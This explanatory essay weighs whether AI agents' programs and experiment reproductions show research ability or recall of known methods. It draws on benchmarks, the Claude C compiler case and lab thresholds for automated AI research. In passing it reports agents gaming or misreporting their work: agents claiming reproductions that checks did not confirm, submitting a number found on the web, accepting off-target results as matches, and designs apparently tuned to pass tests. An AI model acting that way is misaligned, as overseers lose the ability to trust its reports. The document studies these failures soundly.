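# Telling research ability from the reproduction of known methods in AI-built programs and experiments

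## From a working program to a claim about research ability

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing code, running it and using the results to decide what to do next. Companies and academic groups now give agents whole technical jobs, such as building a program, training another AI system or carrying out an experiment, and the agents often finish with little or no human help. Some people conclude that a system that can do this work can do research. Others think the agent is carrying out a method that people worked out years ago and that was in its training data, which is useful but different from research. A working program is consistent with both views, so it cannot show by itself which is right.

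### A spacecraft that learns to land

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Write a program that learns by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft on a marked pad. Stop when it lands safely almost every time." An hour later the agent delivers a program. For the first few hundred practice flights, the craft tumbles and crashes. After several thousand, it lands on the pad, and in 100 fresh test flights it lands softly 97 times. The user gave no hints or corrections, and this was the agent's first attempt.

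What the agent wrote is a policy-gradient learner. A policy is a rule that turns the craft's instrument readings (height, speed, tilt) into a choice of which engine to fire. Here the rule is a small neural network, in effect a long formula with several thousand adjustable numbers, and its output is a probability for each engine. At the start the numbers are random and so is the flying. The simulator scores every flight, high for a soft landing and low for a crash. The program then nudges all the numbers so that the choices it made on good flights become slightly more probable and the choices it made on bad flights slightly less. "Gradient" is the calculus term for the direction of the nudge. In symbols, each choice *a* in a situation *s* changes the adjustable numbers θ by

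Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that choice, R is the flight's score, b is the average score of recent flights, and α is a small step size. Over thousands of flights these nudges add up to competent piloting, although nobody ever wrote down how to fly.

None of this is new. Ronald Williams published the basic rule in 1992, textbooks teach it, and landing a simulated lunar module is a common student exercise with many solutions online. If a language model's training data covers much of the web, it very likely includes the problem, the method, and code that applies the method to the problem.

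### The tempting argument

From the landing program to a conclusion about research takes four premises:

1. The program works.
2. The agent built it unaided.
3. Building such a program took research when people first did it.
4. Whoever does unaided what once took research can do research.

If all four are true, the agent can do research. The logic is fine, so any fault must lie in a premise.

The first three hold, or nearly hold, for the spacecraft. The program does land the craft, though one success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed if the user asked again (and "one-shot", the usual word for such a success, has several meanings). Whether the agent was unaided is a matter of degree. The instruction already mentioned learning by trial and error, and an agent with web access could have copied a solution outright, so we need to find out how results change as the agent gets less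 help. Somebody did have to do research to create the first learner of this kind, but what exactly was new in it, and how anyone could measure that, is a separate and surprisingly hard question.

The argument depends on the remaining premise, premise 4, which is false as stated. Some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century worked on how to find the slope of a curve. A sixteen-year-old can now do it in a minute without help, but we don't conclude from this that they could have invented calculus.

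The argument looks sound only if "unaided" changes meaning between premises 2 and 4. If it means that nobody helped during the work, then the agent was unaided, and so was the sixteen-year-old, but premise 4 is plainly wrong. If it also means that nobody had supplied the method beforehand, premise 4 becomes quite plausible, but premise 2 is almost certainly false, because the agent's training supplied the method.

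A fair reply is that working researchers also spend most of their time on methods they learned from other people, so knowing the literature should hardly count against an agent. It matters more whether the agent could have succeeded without the solution, which suggests revising the premise to say that whoever does what once took research, *without having seen the solution*, can do research. The revised premise is much more believable but much harder to apply, because someone has to establish what the agent had seen. Premise 4 depends on whether the agent recalled a solution or worked one out, whether its best solutions contain anything but known parts, and whether it can make progress on problems that nobody has solved or on questions with no fixed answer to check against.

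### Some terms

An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold* (or "harness"), the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A capable model can fail because its scaffold is poor. To test for this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the two experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a different model in a different scaffold. Nearly every failure recurred, so the scaffold is unlikely to have caused the failures in that experiment.

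A *verifier* is an automatic check that scores a submission. In the spacecraft example, the verifier is a script that flies 100 fresh landings and counts the soft ones. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final submission. The user in the example saw one run.

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing was added to its training data. Policy gradients predate every language model's cutoff by decades. If a solution first appeared after the cutoff, the model cannot have memorized it, although an agent with a web browser may still look it up. Kirgis and colleagues ruled out both memorization and lookup by taking their questions from papers that were not yet public.

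### The stages of research

A research project involves choosing a question and a method, designing experiments, implementing them (writing, debugging and running the code), and interpreting the results. It can go well at one stage and badly at the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of skill at designing experiments, divides this work into two abilities, implementation and research taste. Research taste, or research judgement, is the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running, and what to conclude from them.

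On this scheme, nearly everything the agent did in the spacecraft project was implementation, so its success is evidence of implementation ability. The user chose the question. The agent chose the method, but because textbooks cover the whole exercise, that was close to looking up the answer. The job needed few experiments beyond trying some settings, and interpreting the results meant counting landings.

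A project with more research in it might start by investigating why those three flights crashed and whether a different scoring rule would prevent the crashes. If a change to the program raised the count from 97 to 98, the project would also need to establish whether that was an improvement or luck. Models still handle this last question worse than good researchers do. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later dismissed any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

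Agents can do more than implement. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark measures judgement separately by splitting the work between two agents. The model under evaluation describes experiments in words and reads the reports, while a second agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks through the same coding agent, and the best human attempt set the standard. The score, called a compute multiplier, is the computing time the human needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It succeeded at designing experiments, but on problems that somebody else had chosen and that came with a fast, clean score.

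Agents did less well in a study that gave them a research question but no score to work toward. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 of model usage, then asked the paper's authors to review the result. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The main model was Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Even so, the agents managed the engineering but fell short on the research within the same project, and a verifier that checked only whether the code ran would have passed both papers.

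### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of accelerating AI progress depend heavily on this distinction. In the usual forecast, AI systems take over AI research and build better systems that do the research even faster, so progress speeds up even with a fixed stock of chips. This requires agents that can handle every stage of research. If they can only implement ideas, people still have to supply the questions and the judgement, and that becomes the slow step. Some forecasters single out novel ideas as the bottleneck.

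Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. When they put this one measurement into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, its probability that improving research taste alone would be enough to set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call the exercise naive, because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly on the large, messy projects of the leading companies as it does on eight tasks that each fit on one graphics processor. The benchmark also leaves out choosing a problem, and if models improve more slowly at that, the results are upper bounds.

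The leading AI companies have a more immediate stake. Each publishes a safety framework that sets thresholds for the capabilities that would call for stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", when its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI would accept as a sign of this either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement in models, such as the step from its o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up for several months. The company must tighten security at High and, at Critical, halt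 further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework, which dates from April 2025, "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

High requires fewer of the stages of research than Critical does. A research engineer mostly builds what somebody else has decided to build, so an agent with excellent implementation and little judgement could arguably reach High. A research scientist needs the other stages too. Successes like the landing program are therefore weak evidence of High and very little evidence of Critical. OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra meets High, the first model it has deployed externally to do so (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A smaller problem is the wording of Critical. An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*,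 objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a "superhuman research-scientist" from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show. This is a good objection, because without a criterion the company can read the same benchmark result as crossing the threshold or as insignificant.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) also gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research and development. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", with costs within a factor of five, which by definition covers every stage of research. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D".

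Anthropic defines the acceleration as "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate the company would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. For example, if a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating "research and/or engineering", and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Because of the "or", the threshold could still be met if agents doubled the pace of progress by running published recipes on an enormous scale, without any new ideas.

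Jaffe and Sherburn say that the 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's own framework, like the other two frameworks, treats automated AI research as a capability to track.

Such thresholds have been hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier and lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace flat. In the same note, the company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

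## Reproducing known work with more or less help

An agent reproduces something when it obtains a result that people have already obtained, or builds a program that people have already built. The spacecraft lander was a reproduction. How much skill a reproduction takes depends on what the agent has to start with, since rerunning an author's code is much easier than writing that code from the published description. Researchers have tested agents with five different amounts of help:

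| The agent starts with | Missing | The agent must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The released code and data | A working installation | The right software versions, repairs to whatever no longer runs, and the right number from the output |
| Part of the code | Some of the functions that do the main work | Replacements that fit the rest of the code |
| The paper alone | All of the code | A complete implementation, including details that the paper leaves out |
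| The running program, without its source | The code and any account of its internal design | A design for the whole program, and rules of behavior inferred from its output |
| A short description | A reference to compare the result with | Almost everything, often including a way to tell whether the result is right |

The order only roughly follows difficulty. A running program reveals less about its design than a paper does, but the agent can compare its own work with the program at any time. With a paper, it can compare its work only with the few published numbers.

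### Running the released code

Research code often fails on a new computer because it depends on particular versions of other software. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues built the benchmark *CORE-Bench* (2024) around this problem, using papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences whose code they knew to run. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and the README file, but no installation script. The agent has to install the software, find and run the right script, and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median value for a heart measurement.

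In 2024 the best agent scored 60% at the easiest level. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 26.7% at the hardest level in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents on many benchmarks. By June 2026 the benchmark was saturated. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that the best agent solved all 39 tasks of a corrected version and the next four missed one task each. They also wrote 19 tasks from other fields, mostly engineering and physics, and two of the twelve agents they tried solved them all.

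Better models explain only part of this rise. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the corrected tasks in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and 94.9% in Codex CLI, a scaffold from OpenAI. Nadgir and colleagues also found errors in 15 of the original tasks, including wrong answer keys, that made agents look worse than they were. They found shortcuts in 20 tasks, such as files that already contained the answer, that inflated agents' results. Both problems were hard to spot until agents got far enough to run into them.

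Agents have to be good at diagnosing problems here. In one task the paper's code crashed because the path to the working folder was longer than the 108 bytes that the operating system allows for a socket, a channel between running processes. Several agents worked this out and switched off the parallel data loading that needed the socket. Attempts that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for attempts that gave up on the original code and rewrote it. Harder tasks may push agents into rewriting, but the gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. In a different kind of failure, GPT-5.4, running in CORE-Agent, found the data folder empty because of a broken link, searched the web for the paper's results, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

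These skills save people time. Five of the researchers who ran the study tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent, and the sessions without an agent took about twice as long. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after the initial setup. The experiment measured only speed, because nobody had established the correct results.

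Agents can score almost perfectly on CORE-Bench and still fail to rerun some papers that come with code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the materials released with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, it set one number to reproduce, a tolerance, and a budget of computing time. One paper, for example, reports an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent has to work out the settings from the paper, run the experiment itself, and reach that figure within the tolerance. A separate language model then checks the result by tracing the agent's number back through the logs. This check was necessary because the agents claimed 128 reproductions and it confirmed only 73.

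For papers with code, data and weights (the numbers that a trained network has learned), the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34, or 41%. For papers without released weights, where the agent had to train the model first, it reproduced 9 of 33, or 27%. This difference could be due to chance. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and using weaker models may explain much of the gap from the CORE-Bench scores. The material is also messier than CORE-Bench's. In 18 of the 136 runs with everything available, the agent measured the wrong released file or model, and for seven papers the released settings differed from the published ones.

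### Filling in missing code

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, varied how much of an experiment's code they removed. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four papers and 85 functions, short blocks of code essential to the papers' experiments. They deleted between one and five functions and gave the agent the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper without its numerical results. The agent passed if every result was within 5% of the original code's.

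The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models' pass rates were close to zero. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had half an hour and one dollar per attempt, so these pass rates are out of date.

Most of the fall from one function to two, which Kim and colleagues call "precipitous", is what we would expect if the agent's chances of restoring each function were independent. An agent with a 36.5% chance of restoring any one function would restore two of them 13% of the time (0.365 × 0.365) and five less than 1% of the time. The actual scores are a little lower, so they provide little evidence that writing a whole experiment takes a different kind of ability from writing a piece of one.

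Comparing results with and without the paper is more informative. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the time when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it couldn't, because the surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. With four missing, it failed every time without the paper. So filling in one missing function mostly shows that an agent can read code. The agent has to turn a described idea into code only when much of the program is missing.

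### Working from the paper alone

In PaperBench, an early benchmark for this by Starace and colleagues (2025), agents had to replicate 20 papers from another machine-learning conference, ICML 2024, without the authors' code. A language model graded them against detailed rubrics that the papers' authors had helped write. The rubrics give partial credit. RECLAIM uses a stricter measure, the share of papers for which the agent reproduces the published number.

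The agents did poorly on the 33 RECLAIM papers without released code. The best agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 12% from 41% with everything available. People also find this hard. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort by Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. The agents' and Raff's success rates can't be compared directly, because the papers are different and Raff's project was long, but they suggest that missing details in the papers are not the agents' only problem.

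The logs are consistent with this. In 38 of the 132 runs without released code, the agent wrote its version of the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 24 it ran the wrong experiment, and in ten it never started one. Runs seldom failed for lack of computing time, since the average failed run across all the papers used 29% of its budget. When agents successfully rebuilt a method, they typically compared a rebuilt part with a figure in the paper before using much computing time on it.

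Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, got far better results. They gave a GPT-5.4 agent four papers about applying machine learning to the equations of physics, forbade it to use the authors' code, and ran it three times on each paper. The agent had to list the claims it would reproduce, write down beforehand what would count as a match, and link each match to a recorded computation. It matched all 158 claims it had listed, and each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours.

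This doesn't show that a better model and a good workflow raise the success rate from 15% to 100%. The papers are older, and three of them, from 2016 and 2017, introduced methods that now have many public implementations. Banning the original code can't remove what the model learned about those methods in training. Bilionis co-wrote the fourth paper. The agent also chose its own targets, and for one paper it listed eight claims in two of the runs and 25 in the third.

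Hans and Bilionis ran a check that the agent had no control over. They tested 39 numerical results against fixed error limits, based mostly on the accuracy reported in the original papers. Thirty-seven passed, which is a strong result. The agent had counted the other two as matches under its own rules, although one had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%.

### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

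A running program shows what it does but, unlike a paper, doesn't explain how its method works. The research institute Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark in 2026 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In this benchmark, the agent has to write a complete copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for cryptography, compression and biology.

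The agent can run the original program with any input and see the output, but it can't look inside the program. It also has the documentation and a set of example tests, but no internet access. One of the targets selects and reorders the columns of a data file. To copy it, the agent has to find out what happens when a user names a column that doesn't exist, or names the same column twice, and it has to reproduce any error message down to the punctuation. It then has to design a structure for the whole program that produces all of this behavior, since it has no source code to translate.

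When the agent submits its copy, Epoch AI moves the code to a separate machine that doesn't have the original program and compares the outputs on hundreds or thousands of tests. A copy counts as a solution only if every output is identical. On average, 34% of the tests are ones the agent has never seen. Without hidden tests, it could pass by storing a table of the expected outputs. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

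The budgets are far larger than in most coding benchmarks. A run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human intervention.

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. That range is too wide for an exact speedup to mean much, but even two weeks is a substantial piece of work. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and got one rare case wrong, in a command for editing date annotations. Strictly speaking, they fail the benchmark, but Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, which seems fair.

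The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the overall scores from June. Opus 4.7 solved 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs. In *Import AI 466*, Clark quotes the authors as saying that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect copy, and four more had a copy that passed over 99% of the tests. The hardest was ruff, which checks and reformats Python code.

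Accounts differ on whether any model solved the largest programs. The Decoder reports that none did, but Clark quotes the researchers as listing large programs among the successes, including pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The two accounts may use different standards for success, since the researchers also call the gotree copies successful.

Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard with a harder set of tasks. It leaves out the small programs, and agents must copy each of the 15 medium and large ones in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. An agent gets three runs per task, each with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The June scores include the small programs, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard scores. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved.

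The target programs are mostly open-source, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization and found mixed evidence. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that the results "were not dominated by memorization", but that memorization may have contributed.

That conclusion seems about right. The failures show that having seen the source code isn't enough, and the successes make it unlikely that an agent needs to have memorized it. But a screen can miss things, and a model may remember how a program is organized without being able to recite its code. Copies in Ada are limited as evidence for the same reason. An agent that rewrites a Go program in Ada can't paste remembered text, but it can still use a remembered design.

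Even with this doubt, MirrorCode is the best evidence here of engineering ability. An agent rebuilding gotree has to plan a large program, keep its parts consistent over many hours, and track down small differences in behavior. Rerunning released code requires some of the same debugging skill but none of the planning.

### Working from a short description

This is the least help, but the task can still be easy if the description names a familiar kind of program, as it did in the spacecraft project. The C compiler that Claude agents wrote at Anthropic is a much larger example. The description may also include a way to test the result, as "lands safely almost every time" does.

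Scoring is much harder when there is no such test. Salunkhe and colleagues describe one attempt, Scientist-Bench, in which the agent gets a recent paper's datasets, 15 to 20 of its references and a description of its method, but not the paper itself. A language model then compares the agent's work with the human original. The share of AI-written papers rated comparable to the originals ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on which model was the judge, so the score depends more on the judge than on the agent.

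### Does filling the gaps count as research?

In all of these tests somebody else chose the goal, and in nearly all of them somebody else set the standard of success. MirrorCode is an extreme case. The people who wrote gotree had already decided that biologists needed such a toolkit, which commands it should have, and what each should do. The agent has no reason to ask whether a command is useful or its output correct. If the original has a bug, the copy must reproduce it to pass.

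Deciding what would count as a result is part of research judgement, and most reproduction benchmarks leave it out. Hans and Bilionis's study is a partial exception because the agent set its own standards, though not consistently. For one paper, the agent chose the same type of standard in all three runs for only 5 of 11 claims. It sometimes required numerical agreement in one run but only a similar pattern in another.

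A defender of these benchmarks could reply that reproduction involves more research than this suggests. Papers leave out settings and steps, so the agent has to guess what is missing, design a test of the guess and interpret the result, as researchers do. An agent probing an unfamiliar program similarly forms a hypothesis about a rule, picks an input that would expose a mistake, and revises the hypothesis. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and takes MirrorCode as a sign that agents may be able to learn from the world well enough to recreate the things they interact with.

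The reply is partly right, because Hans and Bilionis's agent did some experimental work on a small scale. It had to supply details of sampling and training that the papers omit, and across the 12 runs it replaced 25 computations that had failed or needed correction.

But an agent with this skill should test its guesses even when the task doesn't require it, and the agents in RECLAIM often didn't. Their most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was rebuilding a method without checking it, usually with plenty of computing time left. Something similar happened in MirrorCode, where checking is easy. Salunkhe and colleagues cite the MirrorCode finding that 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half of its tokens, and that agents submitted once the visible tests passed. They could have kept probing the original program for cases that the hidden tests might cover. On this evidence, agents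 make good use of checks that the task provides but are much less reliable at inventing their own.

The weak point in this argument is that RECLAIM didn't include the strongest models. Unchecked rebuilding was already rarer in its two best agents than in its two worst, so the problem may disappear as models improve. Hans and Bilionis used a stronger model, but their workflow required the checks, and they didn't try the same papers without that workflow. A more decisive experiment would give the leading models the RECLAIM papers that have no released code, with no special workflow, and count how often the models check their work.

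Even an agent that checked everything would have the help of a published result to aim for, which researchers doing new work don't have. Suppose its version of the satellite-image experiment reaches 70%. The paper reports 79.42%, so the agent can tell that something is probably wrong and keep looking for the mistake. The first person to run the experiment would have to decide whether 70% was the result of a mistake or how well the method works.

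## Recalling a solution or working it out

Even when nobody gives an agent a published result to aim for, its model may have been trained on the whole solution. This is a form of contamination, which means that a test's solution is in the training data or available to the agent during the test. Contamination is almost certain for familiar kinds of program. But we can't infer from this how the agent used its training, because "it was in the training data" can mean at least three things.

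The agent may have copied lines of code from its training data, perhaps with new variable names. It may have recalled a design, that is, which parts such a program has and how they fit together, but written new code for each part. Or it may have learned general principles in training, such as how probability and calculus work, from which it can build a design for the task.

For the spacecraft program, copying would mean repeating a tutorial's code. Recalling a design would mean remembering that the usual solution uses a small network, an average of recent scores and an update after each flight. Working from principles would mean finding the change in θ that raises the expected score and deriving the update rule from that.

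| | The code should show | If the task changes, the agent should |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Long matches with existing code, including comments, odd names and bugs | Fail once the change calls for code that the original lacks |
| Recalled design | Few matching lines, but the usual parts in the usual order | Cope while the usual design still fits, and get stuck when it doesn't |
| General principles | The usual design where it suits the task, and departures from it elsewhere | Do worse only as far as a skilled person would too |

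A large program can contain both recalled and worked-out parts. On a standard task, a remembered design and one worked out from principles may lead to much the same code, because the usual design became usual for good reasons. Reading the source can expose copying, but it rarely distinguishes remembering a design from understanding it, so an evaluator has to change the task to find out.

### The Claude C compiler

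Programmers have examined one case in unusual detail, the C compiler that Claude agents wrote at Anthropic in early 2026. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how he told 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, to write the compiler from scratch in Rust. The scaffold kept each agent in an endless loop. An agent picked a task, added a small file to the shared code repository so that the others would not take the same task, did the work and moved on to the next.

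The agents had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It can also compile the game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg. It passes about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler relied on GCC, the standard free C compiler, in two places. On x86 processors, Linux starts with a stage of 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler needed over 60 kilobytes for this stage, so GCC compiled it instead. The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy when Carlini wrote, and he used GCC's versions for the demonstration video.

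The agents seem to have finished both since then. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's README file, lists PostgreSQL as now working without outside tools and passing all 237 of its regression tests. Claude wrote that file except for one paragraph, in which a person warns that the documentation may make false claims.

According to the same paragraph, a person wrote test cases but never helped with debugging. This is accurate but understates the role of the tests. Carlini says he spent most of his effort on them and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites, wrote verifiers, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added an automatic check that stopped this.

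His most important contribution was a comparison with GCC. Linux has thousands of source files, and an error in any of them can stop it from starting. The agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini, rather than the agents, thought of a neat test that compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting Linux worked, the bug wasn't in the agents' share of the files. If it didn't, the test could move more of those files to GCC until only a few could contain the bug. Each agent could then look for a different bug.

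Carlini also chose part of the architecture in advance. He asked for an internal representation in SSA form, in which each variable is assigned a value only once, because that makes a program easier to optimize. He left the details to the agents.

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used framework for building compilers, and its C compiler, Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls Claude's compiler a "competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong team of undergraduates might build. The first major version already had the classic architecture, and some internal operations have LLVM's names, such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg. Lattner thinks that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and he writes, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He still considers the compiler a milestone because the agents kept a large system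 coherent.

All of this fits a recalled design, though there is decent evidence against large-scale copying. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, an experienced compiler writer at first assumed that the agents had regurgitated pieces of existing compilers, but searches for a selection of the source comments found no matches. The same review found that the source contains code for a standard optimization that avoids computing the same expression twice, yet in a few test programs the optimization never happened. An agent that remembered that compilers have such a part, but never checked what its own version did, could easily produce this.

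Lattner thought several design choices looked like attempts to pass tests rather than to handle C in general, and he expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, found this about half right. In early results that he cites, the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr reduced each failure he found to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, roughly 200,000 new programs from each tool produced no failures. The tools generate only a subset of C, but 11 repairs would hardly have been enough if the agents had shaped the whole compiler around its tests.

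The bugs are evidence against copying. Regehr describes most of them as mistakes made by someone who implements C without reading the standard closely, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. Code copied from GCC therefore shouldn't contain them, though new code written to a remembered plan might.

The programmer antirez, who created Redis, draws a similar conclusion from the trouble with the assembler. Writing an assembler is mechanical work, so it should have been one of the easy parts if models just reproduced programs stored during training. This is a good argument against copying, but a weaker one against recalling a design, because an agent can remember how an assembler is organized without remembering the long list of exact instruction codes it needs.

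Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access, but the label is disputed. The term traditionally implies a stricter separation. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when Compaq cloned the start-up software of IBM's personal computer in 1982, one team studied the original and wrote a specification, and another team built the new version from it. Claude in effect filled both roles, since its training data almost certainly included GCC and LLVM. One critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) objected that the agents had trained "on the same code they were asked to reproduce". Lattner reports that observers have found standard headers and utility code that strongly resemble existing versions, so those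 parts may include some copying.

Lattner finds it "ridiculous" to criticize the compiler for learning from earlier ones: "I certainly learned from GCC when building Clang!" This is a reasonable defense against a charge of cheating, but it doesn't help much in judging research ability. Someone who learned from GCC may later design something GCC lacks, and we judge them as a researcher by that work. The compiler project includes no such work, and Carlini didn't ask for any.

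### Comparing the output with earlier code and text

Searching for a few comments, as Shape of Code did, is a crude way to look for copying. Plagiarism detectors such as JPlag are more systematic. JPlag ignores names and comments, reduces each program to a sequence of structural elements, such as loop starts and function calls, and measures how much of one sequence reappears in another.

Dan Blanchard used JPlag on chardet, a Python library that works out which character encoding a text uses. In March 2026, after maintaining chardet for over a decade, he released a complete rewrite made with Claude. Willison reports that the rewrite had a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release and 0.64% with version 1.1. Comparisons between other releases gave around 80 to 93%, which shows that JPlag does detect inherited code in this library.

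Blanchard concluded that the new code was independent of the old. The numbers support this if "independent" means that Claude didn't copy the text, but they don't show that Claude worked out the design. Blanchard knew the old code intimately and wrote the requirements for the design document. Claude had probably trained on chardet, and it consulted one file of the old version during the work. The similarity score of a character detector written by somebody who had never seen chardet would be a useful second control. Without it, we can't say whether 1.29% is as low as a truly independent program would score.

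Low similarity is weak evidence even against copying if the copier restructures the code. Hebisch (2026), in a reply on the comp.compilers newsgroup, points out that a purely mechanical process can rename variables, replace one control structure with another, and split or merge functions. JPlag ignores the renaming, but enough restructuring will prevent it from detecting the copy.

antirez checked for copying with other agents rather than a similarity score. He had Claude Code write an emulator of the Z80, a 1970s processor, using documentation that an earlier session had collected. The agent had no internet access and got no hints. In 20 to 30 minutes it wrote 1,200 lines of code that passed two demanding test programs. He then told fresh sessions of Claude Code and Codex that the emulator was probably stolen and asked them to find the source. They compared it with the major existing emulators,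 and the only similarities they found were well-known patterns and details that the Z80 requires.

An agent can recognize a borrowed structure that JPlag would miss, but its verdict is only an opinion, and antirez didn't test the agents on an emulator that somebody had actually copied. His account of the process is more persuasive. The agent built up groups of instructions one at a time, introduced bugs, and found them by testing, which isn't what reproducing a memorized program would look like. He suggests repeating the job without documentation and comparing the results, which he had no time to do. That would show how much of the emulator came from memory.

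Researchers can also compare a model's output with the web as a whole, as Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) did for ordinary prose in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave models 3,696 everyday requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters. On average, 8 to 15% of a model's text lay inside such a match, and the share reached over 27% for encyclopedia entries. Only about 0.01% of texts contained a match of 1,000 characters.

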